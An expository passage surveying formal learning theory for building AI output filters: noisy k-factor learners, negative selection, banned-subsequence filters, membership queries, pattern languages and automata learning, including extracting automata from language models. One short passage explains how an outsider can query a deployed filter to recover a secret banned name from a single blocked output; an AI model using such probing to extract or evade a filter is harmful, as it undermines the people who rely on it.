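Wu and Heinz (2023), in *String Extension Learning Despite Noisy Intrusions*, study whether a k-factor learner can detect wrong examples by how rare their fragments are. They assume each example is wrong with a known probability η, the noise rate. Their first algorithm, SENTIA1, keeps a fragment only if the share of examples containing it exceeds η. The second, SENTIA2, finds the rarest fragment, deletes every example that contains it, and repeats until another deletion would remove more than a share η of the examples.

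They illustrate both with the strings aaa, aaaab, bb, aa, ab, aab, baa and abb. Safe outputs consist of one or more a's, optionally followed by a single b, so bb, baa and abb are wrong. Each permitted fragment, including the markers for how a string begins and ends, occurs in at least three of the eight strings, and each forbidden one in at most two. With η set to 30 per cent, SENTIA1 therefore finds exactly the right list despite the three wrong examples. SENTIA2 stops after deleting two strings, keeps abb, and so permits bb. With η set to 40 per cent, SENTIA2 deletes all three wrong strings, but SENTIA1 bans every output that ends in a, because only three of the eight examples do. A small error in the noise rate can therefore make a filter miss unsafe outputs or block safe ones.

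Wu and Heinz prove that SENTIA1 converges to the right list if, from some point on, every permitted fragment occurs in more than a share η of the examples and no forbidden fragment does. They prove a similar result for SENTIA2. Without such conditions, both algorithms fail on every class that contains a language with at least two strings. For SENTIA1, the proof uses a source that produces one safe string once and a different one forever after. The share of examples that contain the first string's fragments falls towards zero, so the algorithm eventually discards those fragments as noise.

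This condition is hard to meet for word pairs. An output of 200 words has at most 199 different pairs, so fewer than 199/η pairs can each occur in more than a fraction η of the outputs. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, SENTIA1 can permit fewer than 19,900 of the 2.5 billion pairs, and almost any ordinary output will contain a banned pair. The algorithm is better suited to small alphabets, where each permitted fragment can be common.

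If the noise rate η is unknown, Wu and Heinz suggest training with several values and comparing the results on a separate set of examples. For an output filter, that set would need both safe and reliable unsafe examples. With only safe examples, the lowest value would always perform at least as well as any other, because lowering η never removes a fragment from SENTIA1's list.

### Negative selection

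Computer security researchers had arrived at much the same idea in the 1990s. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, took it from the immune system, which makes T cells with random receptors and destroys those that react to the body's own proteins. Their negative selection algorithm generates random strings, discards any that match the data to be protected, and keeps the rest as "detectors". If a detector later matches the data, the data must have changed, perhaps because of a virus. This method can catch new viruses, which a scanner for known viruses cannot.

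Two strings match if they agree in at least r consecutive positions. In one example, r is 2 and the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The algorithm discards the random strings 1000 and 1100, because each agrees with 0000 in at least two consecutive positions, and keeps 1101, which matches none of the four.

Generating detectors at random was slow because a detector cannot match any protected string. With strings of 32 bits and r = 8, a random string has about a 5 per cent chance of matching any given protected string. To obtain 46 detectors, Forrest and colleagues generated 69 random strings on average when they protected 8 strings, but 34,915 when they protected 128. By their formula, protecting 1,000 strings would require about 10²⁴ random strings. The 46 detectors also covered only some of the possible changes, and with 128 protected strings they missed a random change in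 about 16 per cent of trials.

*Search and Learning in the Immune System*, a dissertation by Textor (2011), describes how the slow generation of detectors damaged the method's reputation. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* had introduced two algorithms whose running time grew only linearly with the number of protected strings but exponentially with r. Later work concluded that generating detectors was equivalent to an NP-complete problem, one of a family for which no efficient algorithm is known. Textor shows that this conclusion was mistaken. Thomas Stibor had converted the detector problem into Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete, but proving that detectors are hard to generate would require converting an NP-complete problem into the detector problem.

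*Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2011) solves this problem by building an automaton instead of generating detectors. The automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and classifies it exactly as the complete set of detectors would. Building it takes time proportional to the number of examples, their length, r and the size of the alphabet, and checking a string takes time proportional to the string's length.

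The reason is easiest to see for "r-chunk" detectors, which are fragments of r symbols, each tied to one position. A string triggers one of these detectors exactly when it has a fragment that no training string has in the same position, so it is enough to store the fragments that did occur. For 128 strings of 32 bits and r = 8, there are at most 3,200 fragments to store. This is Heinz's learner with a separate list for each position. The other common type, the "r-contiguous" detector, is a full-length string in which no fragment of r symbols may match a training string at the same position. A list of fragments isn't enough for these detectors, so the method relies more on the automaton.

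Textor uses strings of five letters, each a or b, to show how r affects the filter. Seven of the 32 possible strings are training examples.

| r | Strings passed | Of these, not in the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

Researchers in this field called the strings in the last column "holes" and tried to eliminate them. Textor objects that a filter without holes has merely memorised its examples. A hole may be a correct generalisation or a miss, depending on the policy, and the training data isn't enough to determine which.

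With larger alphabets, there may be no good value of r. Textor trained a filter with r-contiguous detectors on 403 ten-character strings from *Moby-Dick* and tested whether it could tell English Bible text from Hiligaynon, a language of the Philippines. With r = 1 it caught little of the Hiligaynon, and with r = 2 it also flagged far too much of the English. Its AUC, the probability that a random Hiligaynon string scores higher than a random English one (counting ties as half), was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

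The AUC rose to 0.86 when Textor scored each string by the number of detectors that matched it, instead of flagging every string with at least one match. A one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that also trains only on normal examples, reached 0.73. As Textor explains in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, a developer can set a threshold on the number of matches and accept some misses in return for fewer over-blocks. If the threshold is higher than one match, the filter no longer has the guarantee that Heinz's learner provides, because it passes some strings that contain unseen fragments.

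Counting detectors does not solve the problem of wrong labels, since no detector matches a training string. Textor tried a variant in which detectors must not match any training string under a strict rule but are compared with new strings under a looser one. On a test with seven Hiligaynon strings, the variant's AUC was 0.80, and it fell only to 0.74 when Textor added those seven strings to the training data. Seven strings are too few to show how well the variant would work in general.

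Fragments of normal behaviour have also worked on data from real computers. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, recorded the requests that several common UNIX programs made to the operating system and found that short sequences of them distinguished normal from abnormal operation well. This case favours a permitted list because a program repeats a limited set of operations and its developers can deliberately run it through most of them.

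*A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) is the broadest test, and used the faster algorithms on 14 real-world datasets. On average, negative selection performed slightly better than all the other methods tested, which were based on kernels (measures of similarity between strings), finite automata and the frequencies of short fragments. This is good evidence that the method's poor reputation was undeserved, but weaker evidence about output filters, because detecting unusual data is a different task from enforcing a policy. An unsafe answer from a chatbot may consist entirely of fragments that are common in its safe answers. Forrest and colleagues recognised in 1994 that a virus assembled from pieces of the protected program would escape their detectors in the same way. They thought such a virus would be very hard to write, but a language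 model can easily rearrange familiar phrases into a new sentence.

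## Banned subsequences and the cost of finding them

A ban on a run of consecutive characters fails when anything comes between them. A filter that blocks "David Mayer" will pass "David R. Mayer" and "D-a-v-i-d M-a-y-e-r". A developer can catch both by banning the name as a subsequence, which blocks every output that contains its characters in order, even if other characters come between them. Some intrusion detectors search computer logs in the same way. Flajolet, Szpankowski and Vallée explain in *Hidden Word Statistics* that the pattern left by an attack has to be a subsequence because unrelated events can occur between its steps.

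Banning short subsequences is a problem because a long text contains almost any of them by accident. Suppose each character of an output is equally likely to be any of 27 symbols. As the filter reads from left to right, each character has a 1 in 27 chance of being the next one needed, so the number of characters matched follows a binomial distribution. An output of 100 characters contains "david mayer" as a subsequence with probability 0.1 per cent. At 200 characters the probability is 13 per cent, and at 500 it is 98 per cent. Real prose behaves similarly. Flajolet and his co-authors found about 1.37 × 10⁴⁸ ways to pick out the letters of "the law is Gaussian" in order from the text of *Hamlet*, which has 120,057 letters without spaces.

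Limiting the gaps between letters reduces false alarms. The phrase doesn't occur in *Hamlet* if its neighbouring letters can be at most 13 places apart, and it occurs 693 times if the limit is 14. But a limit on gaps lets through any output with a longer insertion. Treating words as symbols helps too, because most words are rare, but common words still cause false alarms. When Flajolet and colleagues grouped words by sound and allowed neighbouring words to be up to 100 places apart, they found "who is the king" 1,038 times in the play.

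### Shuffle ideals

A shuffle ideal is the set of all strings that contain at least one of a finite list of banned subsequences. The list never needs to include a string that contains another listed string as a subsequence, because banning the shorter string already blocks everything the longer one would.

Checking an output against one ban takes time proportional to the output's length. For the ban "aab", the filter looks for the first a, then the next a, then the next b after that. In "abcacb" these are at positions 1, 4 and 6, so the filter blocks the output. Taking the earliest match for each letter leaves as much text as possible for the remaining letters, so the search never misses a banned subsequence. The filter can also stop a model mid-sentence, since later text can't undo a completed match.

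Rogers, Heinz and colleagues prove in *On Languages Piecewise Testable in the Strict Sense* that a safe set can be defined by banned subsequences if and only if deleting symbols from a safe string always leaves a safe string. A developer can use this test to check quickly whether banned subsequences can express a policy. A policy that allows either of two chemical names but never both passes, although banned k-factors couldn't express it. Two bans enforce it, one for each order of the names. A policy against false accusations fails, because deleting "not" from "the mayor was not convicted" can turn a true statement into a false one.

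The list of bans is always finite because of Higman's lemma (1952), which states that in any infinite sequence of strings over a finite alphabet, some string is a subsequence of a later one. The shortest possible bans are the unsafe strings that become safe if any one symbol is removed. None of these is a subsequence of another, so there can't be infinitely many.

### Unsafe examples alone

A cautious learner with only unsafe examples can block every output that contains one of those examples as a subsequence. This filter never blocks a safe output, because any output that contains a whole unsafe example also contains the banned subsequence that made the example unsafe.

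The learner changes its filter only when an unsafe example gets past all its earlier bans. By Higman's lemma this can happen only finitely often, so the filter eventually stops changing, and if every unsafe string appears among the examples, the final filter is exactly right. But the lemma gives no bound on the number of changes. Suppose the correct filter bans only the letter a, and the examples are "bbba", "bba", "ba" and "a", in that order. Each one gets past the bans made from the earlier ones, so the filter changes four times. A longer first example would allow more changes.

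The filter is exact only once every banned subsequence has appeared by itself as an example. Until then, it misses any banned subsequence that hasn't appeared this way, because that string contains no shorter unsafe string. This requirement is unrealistic for a chatbot. If the policy bans "mayor" followed by "prison", the learner needs an output consisting of just those two words. A ban made from an ordinary 200-character output is nearly useless, because with 27 equally likely symbols, another output would have to be about 5,400 characters long to have an even chance of containing it as a subsequence.

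### Safe examples alone

Heinz gives a learner for the opposite case. It works like the k-factor learner, but it lists every subsequence of up to k symbols, with or without gaps, that occurs in a safe example. The filter passes an output only if all its subsequences of up to k symbols are on the list. Linguists call the resulting safe sets strictly k-piecewise languages and use them to describe sound patterns that hold at any distance. In Sarcee, for example, a sound like "sh" never comes anywhere after a sound like "s" in a word.

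In Heinz's example, the alphabet is a and b, k is 2, and the policy bans two b's in the same output.

| Safe example | Added to the list | What the filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| aaaa | The empty string, a, aa | Any number of a's |
| aab | b, ab | Also any number of a's followed by one b |
| baa | ba | Every string with at most one b |
| aba | Nothing | Every string with at most one b |

Three examples are enough here. The only pair still missing from the list is bb, and no safe example can ever add it.

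As with k-factors, the filter misses no unsafe outputs if bans of up to k symbols define the policy. It also catches some outputs that the k-factor learner passed. After the safe examples "the mayor went home" and "the clerk went to prison", it blocks "the mayor went to prison", because "mayor" has never come before "prison" in a safe example. But it passes that sentence once the safe examples also include "the mayor spoke to reporters" and "the mayor visited the prison", because every ordered pair of words in it has then appeared in a safe example.

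This filter also over-blocks more. An output of 200 words has 199 pairs of adjacent words but 19,900 pairs of words in order, and all 19,900 must be on the list for the output to pass. The earlier bound on over-blocks, N/(m + 1) after m safe examples, still applies, but N is now far larger because it counts every pair of words that can occur in that order anywhere in a safe output.

*Estimating Strictly Piecewise Distributions* (Heinz and Rogers) replaces the strict list with probabilities. Its model estimates how likely each next symbol is, given which subsequences have already occurred. In principle this requires a separate estimate for every possible set of earlier subsequences, or about 3.8 billion numbers for 27 symbols and k = 2. Assuming that subsequences don't interact reduces this to about 27³, or 19,683. A filter built on such a model could flag improbable outputs instead of blocking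 every unseen pair, but it would no longer guarantee against misses.

### Labelled examples and the search for a fit

With random labelled examples of safe and unsafe outputs, the bound for finite classes gives 360 examples for a banned subsequence of up to 10 characters, the same as for a banned string, because the classes are the same size. One unsafe output of 200 characters reduces this bound to 106 further examples for a banned string, but only to about 345 for a banned subsequence, because a random output of that length contains about a fifth of all possible 10-character strings as subsequences.

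Finding a ban that fits the examples is also hard. Angluin and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any single subsequence occurs in every unsafe example and in no safe one. Their proof encodes logic puzzles as examples. For instance, only two bans, 0000011 and 0010011, fit the unsafe strings 00010011 and 00100011 and the safe strings 0001011, 0100011, 000011 and 0001001. These two bans can represent "false" and "true". Longer strings of the same kind encode n such choices, using two unsafe strings and 4n safe ones, and leave 2ⁿ bans that fit. With 50 choices, 202 strings leave about 10¹⁵ bans. Each condition in the puzzle becomes one more safe string, which rules out exactly the bans that violate the condition. Finding a ban that fits all the examples therefore solves the puzzle.

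An efficient PAC learner that always returned a banned subsequence could also solve these puzzles. If its examples were drawn uniformly at random from the puzzle's strings, and the allowed error were set below the probability of drawing any one string, the learner would have to fit them all. Such a learner can't exist unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP are not equal.

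Angluin and colleagues show that learning is also hard when the learner may return another kind of filter, such as a neural network, that predicts the labels without naming the banned subsequence. An efficient method would break the RSA cryptosystem. They translate a formula built from threshold functions, each of which is true if at least t of its inputs are true, into a banned subsequence, and the values of the formula's variables into an output. The output contains the banned subsequence exactly when the formula is true for those values.

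The translation makes false inputs take up more room. The ban contains two copies of the code for each input, and the output consists of many identical stretches. Both copies fit into one stretch if the input is true but need two if it is false. The ban ends with a row of markers that fits only if at least t stretches are left over. Kearns and Valiant had shown that anyone who could learn such formulas efficiently could invert RSA encryption, so anyone who could learn banned subsequences efficiently could do so too.

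These results concern the worst possible source of examples. If every string of length n is equally likely, Angluin and colleagues' algorithm finds the banned subsequence efficiently, one symbol at a time. Once it has found the first few symbols, it locates their earliest match in each example and reads the next character. To test whether the next symbol of the banned subsequence is a, it gives an unsafe example a score of 1 if that character is a and −1/(s − 1) if it isn't, where s is the alphabet size. It reverses the signs for safe examples, then averages all the scores.

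In most examples the character makes no difference to the label, and the scores cancel out on average. It matters only if the output would be unsafe with the right symbol in that place and safe with any other. For a ban of length L, this has probability

P = C(n − 1, L − 1) · (1/s)^(L−1) · (1 − 1/s)^(n−L),

where C(n − 1, L − 1) is the number of ways to choose L − 1 places out of n − 1. The expected score is 2P/s for the right symbol and −2P/(s(s − 1)) for every wrong one, so the learner picks the symbol with the highest average and moves on to the next. If it doesn't know L, it can try every length.

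For a ban of 10 characters, outputs of 200 characters and 27 symbols, the two expected scores differ by 0.0087. By a normal approximation, about 13,000 labelled examples are enough to get all ten symbols right with 95 per cent confidence. This is far more than 360, but the computation is trivial and the learner finds the exact ban. The method also tolerates wrong labels, unlike the learners that keep lists of fragments. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, the difference between the scores shrinks by a fifth, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples.

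*Learning Shuffle Ideals Under Restricted Distributions* (Chen, 2014) extends the result to strings whose symbols are independent but not equally likely. In this setting, each position in the banned subsequence can allow several alternatives, such as synonyms. A second extension covers strings in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, provided no transition is too rare. Neither extension covers a chatbot's output, where each word can depend on all the text before it. For strings from any source, Chen offers a greedy method that also builds the banned subsequence one symbol at a time. The method has no guarantee, but it was faster and more accurate than a standard kernel method on a real dataset.

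### Asking a labeller

The search becomes much easier if the learner can choose which strings to have labelled. In a membership query, the learner asks a labeller whether a particular string is unsafe. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles, 2026) uses these queries to shrink an unsafe example to a banned subsequence. The learner deletes one symbol and asks about the result. If the shorter string is still unsafe, the learner keeps it and continues from there. If not, the learner restores the symbol and tries the next one. When no symbol can be deleted without making the string safe, the remaining string is a banned subsequence.

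Suppose the policy bans "ab" and the learner starts with the unsafe string "cabcb".

| Question | String asked about | Answer | String kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcb | Unsafe | abcb |
| 2 | bcb | Safe | abcb |
| 3 | acb | Unsafe | acb |
| 4 | cb | Safe | acb |
| 5 | ab | Unsafe | ab |
| 6 | b | Safe | ab |
| 7 | a | Safe | ab |

Mousawi and colleagues state that this takes O(n²) questions for an example of length n, but n questions are enough. Questions 4 and 6 were unnecessary, because "cb" and "b" are subsequences of "bcb", which the labeller had already called safe. Once the learner has had to restore a symbol, that symbol will always be needed, so the learner can stop after one pass through the string.

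Binary search needs even fewer questions when the ban is short. The learner first finds the shortest unsafe beginning of the output. It asks whether the first half is unsafe, then tries a shorter beginning if it is and a longer one if it isn't. The last character of the shortest unsafe beginning is the last character of a ban. The learner keeps this character, drops everything after it, and searches the same way for the ban's previous character. Finding a 10-character ban in a 200-character output takes at most 88 questions.

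An outsider can run the same queries on a working filter. If a company bans the name of a secret project and anyone can submit text to the filter, an outsider needs only one blocked output to recover the name.

If there is only one ban and it has at most 10 characters, the learner doesn't need an unsafe example to start with. The alphabet written out ten times contains every string of up to 10 characters as a subsequence, so it must be unsafe. With 27 symbols, this starting string has 270 characters, and binary search finds the ban in at most 99 questions. No method can guarantee finding it in fewer than 48, because 47 yes-or-no answers can't distinguish between 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible bans.

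The learner can also handle exactly two bans. Once it has found one, it needs a string that avoids this ban but contains every other candidate of a given length. Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, and the known ban is "ab". The string "bcbcaacac" has no b after its first a, so it avoids "ab", but it contains every other two-letter string. If the labeller calls it unsafe, it must contain the second ban, and the learner shrinks it as before. If not, the learner builds a similar string for longer candidates.

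The learner has to know that there are two bans. Mousawi and colleagues prove that no learner can always succeed if there may be either one or two bans of any length. However many questions the learner asks, it can't distinguish a ban on "a" alone from bans on both "a" and a run of b's longer than any string it has asked about. A developer can avoid this problem by setting a maximum length for bans.

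With exactly three bans, the number of questions can grow exponentially. Suppose the learner already knows that eleven a's and eleven b's are both banned, and that the third ban is some arrangement of ten a's and ten b's. There are 184,756 such arrangements. A string with eleven a's or eleven b's is unsafe anyway, so asking about it reveals nothing. Any other string has at most ten of each, so it can contain at most one of the arrangements. Each question therefore tests at most one arrangement, and in the worst case the learner needs 184,755 questions to find three bans that total only 42 characters.

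One unsafe output with fewer than eleven a's and fewer than eleven b's would solve this, because its a's and b's, read in order, would be the third banned subsequence. The labeller's yes-or-no answers are very useful for finding out why an output is unsafe, but much less useful for finding an unsafe output.

### When the labeller also returns a near miss

A labeller could say more than "safe" or "unsafe". In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) study labellers who also return an example with the opposite label. In one version, this must be as close as possible to the example being labelled, under an agreed measure of distance. If the task is to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, each yes-or-no answer halves the remaining range, but the closest point with the opposite label is the cut-off itself, so one question is enough.

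The same method works for a single banned subsequence. The learner asks about the empty string, which is safe. The closest unsafe string is the shortest one, which is the banned subsequence itself.

Finding several bans of equal length takes more work. Suppose the bans are "abb" and "bbb", and the labeller measures distance first by length and then by position in alphabetical order. The learner asks about the empty string and receives "abb", so it knows that every ban has three letters. It then asks about "aab", which lies in the middle of the strings before "abb". The closest unsafe string is again "abb", two places away, so the closer strings "aaa", "aab" and "aba" are not banned. The strings left to check are "baa", "bab", "bba" and "bbb". The learner asks about "bba" and receives "bbb", the second ban. One more question, about "bab", rules out the rest.

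With this method, Mousawi and colleagues can find any m bans of equal length using a number of questions at most proportional to m². For three bans, 16 questions are always enough. It is an open problem whether yes-or-no questions alone can find such lists efficiently. Even being shown the closest unsafe string doesn't help a learner that faces either one or two bans of any length, because a long second ban may never be the closest one to anything the learner asks about.

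The learner needs fewer examples because the labeller does more work. A person who can name the shortest unsafe string already knows the banned subsequence and could write the filter themselves. The learner also draws conclusions from what the labeller did not return, so if the labeller offers a small edit that isn't the smallest, the learner may rule out a real ban and miss unsafe outputs. Mansouri and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly how the labeller picks examples, which they acknowledge is often too strong an assumption in practice. It is more realistic when the labeller is software that searches for counterexamples by a fixed rule. If the labeller may return any example of the opposite label within a distance chosen by the learner, the advantage for cut-offs disappears, apart from a constant factor.

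### Misses as examples

Yes-or-no questions work best in combination with outputs that the filter has missed. Mousawi and colleagues prove that a learner can find any list of banned subsequences efficiently if it can ask these questions and also propose a filter and receive an output that the filter judges wrongly. No reviewer could check a filter against every possible output, but reports of misses can supply the wrongly judged outputs. The filter starts by blocking nothing. Whenever someone reports a miss, the learner uses yes-or-no questions to shrink that output to a banned subsequence, then adds it to the list. The list contains only subsequences that are actually banned, so the filter never over-blocks, and each miss reveals a new one. A policy with five banned subsequences therefore leads to at most five misses, if each is reported and dealt with before the next.

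This also limits how many random unsafe examples the learner needs. Suppose there are N bans and the learner goes through m + 1 unsafe outputs from one source. It misses at most N of them. The chance of a miss never rises, because the filter only blocks more over time, so the chance on the last output is at most N/(m + 1). With five bans, 49 unsafe examples are enough to bring the expected miss rate down to 10 per cent, and the learner has to shrink at most five of them. If each has 200 characters, that takes at most 1,000 questions. Without a labeller, the cautious learner might miss almost everything after the same 49 examples, because it could only ban each one whole.

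All this depends on the reviewer's answers being consistent with some list of banned subsequences, and they may not be when a person judges fragments of real text. A reviewer who starts from "the mayor was convicted of bribery" may still see an accusation in "mayor convicted". Banning that subsequence also blocks "the mayor was not convicted" and "the mayor thanked the jury that convicted the thief". A developer can catch such mistakes by testing each new ban on outputs that reviewers have already labelled safe. If the ban blocks any of them, either a label is wrong or banned subsequences can't express the policy.

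## Patterns and finite automata

Passwords, account numbers and access keys often follow a set format, but their characters vary, so a list of banned strings catches only the ones a developer already knows. Suppose a company gives each new user a temporary password made from their user number, such as "id42-k42" for user 42. The filter should also catch passwords the company hasn't issued yet.

Dana Angluin's pattern languages describe formats of this kind. A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables, and its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string. A variable that occurs twice must be replaced by the same string both times. The temporary passwords all fit the pattern idX-kX, where the capital letter X is a variable. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a longer example, 122X5YYX3. The string 12205111103 fits it, with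 0 for X and 11 for Y, but 12253 doesn't, because X and Y would have to be empty. A pattern describes a whole string, so a filter would compare it with each word of an output.

### Finding the most specific pattern

Suppose the learner receives three leaked passwords, "id42-k42", "id47-k47" and "id7-k7". Every symbol in a pattern stands for at least one character, so no pattern that fits all three can have more than six symbols, the length of the shortest password. Shinohara's 1982 algorithm therefore starts with six different variables. It goes through them from left to right and tries replacing each one, first with the character in the same place in the shortest example, then with each variable it has already kept. It makes the first replacement that lets the pattern still fit every example.

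| Replacement tried | Fits all three? | Pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A with i | Yes | iBCDEF |
| B with d | Yes | idCDEF |
| C with 7 | No | idCDEF |
| D with - | Yes | idC-EF |
| E with k | Yes | idC-kF |
| F with 7 | No | idC-kF |
| F with C | Yes | idC-kC |

Fernau, Manea and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Shinohara’s Algorithm for Computing Descriptive Patterns* that the resulting pattern is always as specific as possible, meaning that no pattern with a smaller language fits all the examples. Given only the first two passwords, the learner would have found id4X-k4X, which does not match the third.

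If we ignore variable names, a string fits only finitely many patterns, because no pattern it fits can be longer than the string. The string "ab", for example, fits five: ab, aX, Xb, XY and X. This property of pattern languages is called finite thickness, and it means that unsafe examples alone are enough to identify the right pattern in the limit.

Until then the filter may over-block, because there can be several most specific patterns. Fernau and colleagues give the examples aabaa, babab, aabab and babaa, for which XabaY and XXY are both most specific patterns. If XXY is correct and the learner picks XabaY, the filter blocks the safe string "abbabaa". A cautious learner could block only strings that fit every pattern shared by all the examples, but the number of patterns to check can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest example.

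Even checking one string against one pattern is NP-complete in general, because there can be very many ways to divide the string among the variables. Both this check and Shinohara's algorithm are fast if few variables repeat. The password pattern repeats only one variable, and most real formats are probably as simple.

Adding safe examples makes the computation harder, since finding a pattern that fits every unsafe example and no safe one is NP-hard even if no variable occurs twice. Stephan, Yoshinaka and Zeugmann's *On the Parameterised Complexity of Learning Patterns* mentions another compromise, Lange and Wiehagen's learner, which is fast for all patterns but may guess one that doesn't fit the examples. A filter built this way could let through a password that the learner has already seen.

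An employee who knows how the company makes its passwords can answer more general questions. Angluin's learner asks whether every string in the target language fits a given pattern, for example, "Do all the passwords start with i?" For a pattern of six symbols and an alphabet of 37 characters, it needs at most 244 questions. If the learner already has a password of the shortest possible length, it needs at most 21, because it only has to ask about the characters in that password and which variables are the same.

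### What patterns cannot express

Some formats have optional parts, which could be represented by allowing variables to be empty. Reidenbach, in *Discontinuities in pattern inference*, proves that this change makes the class impossible to identify from positive data if the alphabet has two, three or four letters, and leaves larger alphabets open. A developer can instead use two patterns, one with the optional part and one without. *Learning of Languages Generated by Patterns* shows that a learner can still identify such combinations if the number of patterns in each is limited. Without a limit, Gold's theorem makes identification impossible, because a pattern with no variables matches a single string, so the class would include every finite list of strings.

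Patterns also can't require a variable to be a number, so idX-kX matches "idea-kea", with "ea" for X. Freydenberger and Reidenbach, in *Inferring Descriptive Generalisations of Formal Languages*, study learning when the target isn't a pattern language, so the learner must settle on a pattern that covers it as closely as possible. A filter learned this way eventually catches every unsafe output, but it keeps blocking harmless words like "idea-kea".

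### Regular expressions and automata

A regular expression combines symbols by sequence, choice and repetition, so it can require digits, as in "id, then one or more digits". A finite automaton can do the same job. It reads a string one symbol at a time, tracks only which of a finite number of states it is in, and blocks or passes the string according to its final state. The example needs five states: nothing read yet, "i", "id", "id" followed by digits, and a dead state for strings that can no longer match. Regular expressions in this strict sense can't require two numbers of any length to be equal, as idX-kX does.

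By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify every regular expression from only safe or only unsafe examples. Examples of both kinds are enough in the limit, but finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard. Kearns and Valiant's RSA result applies here as it does to banned subsequences, so learning remains hard even if the learner can return some other kind of filter.

The number of examples is less of an obstacle. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) counts at most 2ⁿ · n^(sn+1) automata with n states and s symbols. For five states and 37 symbols, the bound for finite classes implies that about 3,060 random labelled examples are enough for a 10 per cent error rate with 95 per cent confidence. If the developer knows that only i, d, digits and "anything else" matter, the number of symbols falls to four and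 the number of examples to about 400.

### Learning from questions and corrections

In 1987 Angluin published L*, an efficient algorithm that learns automata from yes-or-no questions and reported errors. The same combination works for learning any list of banned subsequences.

Two beginnings lead to different states if adding the same ending to both makes one unsafe and the other safe. Suppose a policy forbids two digits in a row, and write 7 for any digit and x for any other character. The learner first requests labels for the empty string, "7" and "x". All are safe, so it proposes an automaton with one state that blocks nothing. Someone then reports that this automaton misses "77". It had treated "7" like the empty string, but adding a 7 to both makes only the first unsafe. The learner now compares beginnings by requesting labels for each one alone and with a 7 added.

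| Beginning | Alone | With a 7 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Safe | Safe | 1 |
| 7 | Safe | Unsafe | 2 |
| x | Safe | Safe | 1 |
| 77 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 |
| 7x | Safe | Safe | 1 |
| 777 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 |
| 77x | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 |

From each of the three states, every symbol leads to one of the same three states, so the table defines an automaton, which is exactly correct. The learner needed one miss and ten questions to find it.

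Each correction reveals at least one new state, so learning an automaton with five states takes at most four corrections. The table has at most 950 entries with 37 symbols, and at most 125 if those symbols are sorted into four groups. Without corrections, a learner looking for a single banned six-digit code may have to ask about 999,999 codes.

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes full checks of a proposed automaton as almost always infeasible in practice. Angluin instead tests each proposal on random labelled examples. If the i-th proposal must correctly classify all of (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε examples, a filter with an error rate above ε passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to less than δ. For five states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tests use at most 255 examples in total, compared with 3,060 for a learner that can't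 ask questions.

### Labels for every next symbol

Bhattamishra and colleagues study a different kind of extra information. Their learner receives only strings from the set it has to learn, but each string comes with labels for every prefix, including the empty one. The labels show whether the prefix is in the set and which symbols can come next in a string from the set that starts with that prefix. If the set is the safe set, a label showing that 7 can't follow the prefix "id" rules out every string that starts with "id7".

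Suppose the safe set contains only strings of 1s, and another of the learner's candidates is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s. Every safe example fits both sets, but the labels on a single example rule out the larger one, because they show that 0 can never come next.

The same is true of any two automata that accept different sets, as long as the target set isn't empty. Suppose only one of them accepts a string z. If z is in the target set, then z as an example rules out the wrong automaton. If z isn't in the set but some longer string in the set begins with z, that string's labels show that z isn't in the set. Otherwise, z has a first symbol after which no continuation leads into the set. Some string in the set begins with everything before that symbol, and its labels show that the symbol can't come next.

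A learner can therefore identify any non-empty regular language in the limit by going through all automata in a fixed order and guessing the first that agrees with every label so far. The labels provide the negative information that Gold's game lacks.

Labels that show whether a partial string can still become safe don't make learning computationally easy. Given any hard-to-learn set of N-bit strings, we can add a bit to the end of each string and call the result safe if the original string was in the set or the added bit is 1. Every string can still become safe until its last bit is chosen, so the earlier labels are the same for every string. The only useful label is whether the last bit can be 0, which is the ordinary yes-or-no label of the original string. An efficient learner for the new labels would therefore solve the original problem and break RSA.

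To get around this, Bhattamishra and colleagues let the learner query a language model. Their version of L* checks whether the model can generate a given string, and has it continue a given prefix. The learner's target is the set of strings the model can generate when it samples only from its likelier next tokens, so the model supplies all the labels. The algorithm is efficient if this set is regular, and its PAC guarantee covers strings that the model generates.

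Researchers trained small models on 11 regular languages whose automata needed between 2 and 86 states. For balanced brackets with limited nesting, about 10 labelled strings were enough to recover an automaton with 8 states, and about 100 were enough for one with 86. Ordinary L* failed on the same languages with 1,000 strings, about 99.5 per cent of which were positive.

Another model had learned to write strings with an odd number of 1s. All 1,000 strings sampled from it were correct, but the algorithm recovered an automaton with 26 states, although an automaton for this rule needs only 2. By comparing the recovered automaton with the 2-state one, the researchers took 16 seconds to find 1,000 strings that they expected the model to get wrong, and it got 987 of them wrong.

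They also tested two of Meta's language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which read text byte by byte. One prompt asked for strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000, which stood in for a password or forbidden word. From 100 labelled strings, the algorithm recovered automata that predicted every label correctly on more than 99 per cent of new strings from each model. The automaton for the rule itself didn't predict every label correctly on any string, because neither model followed the rule exactly.

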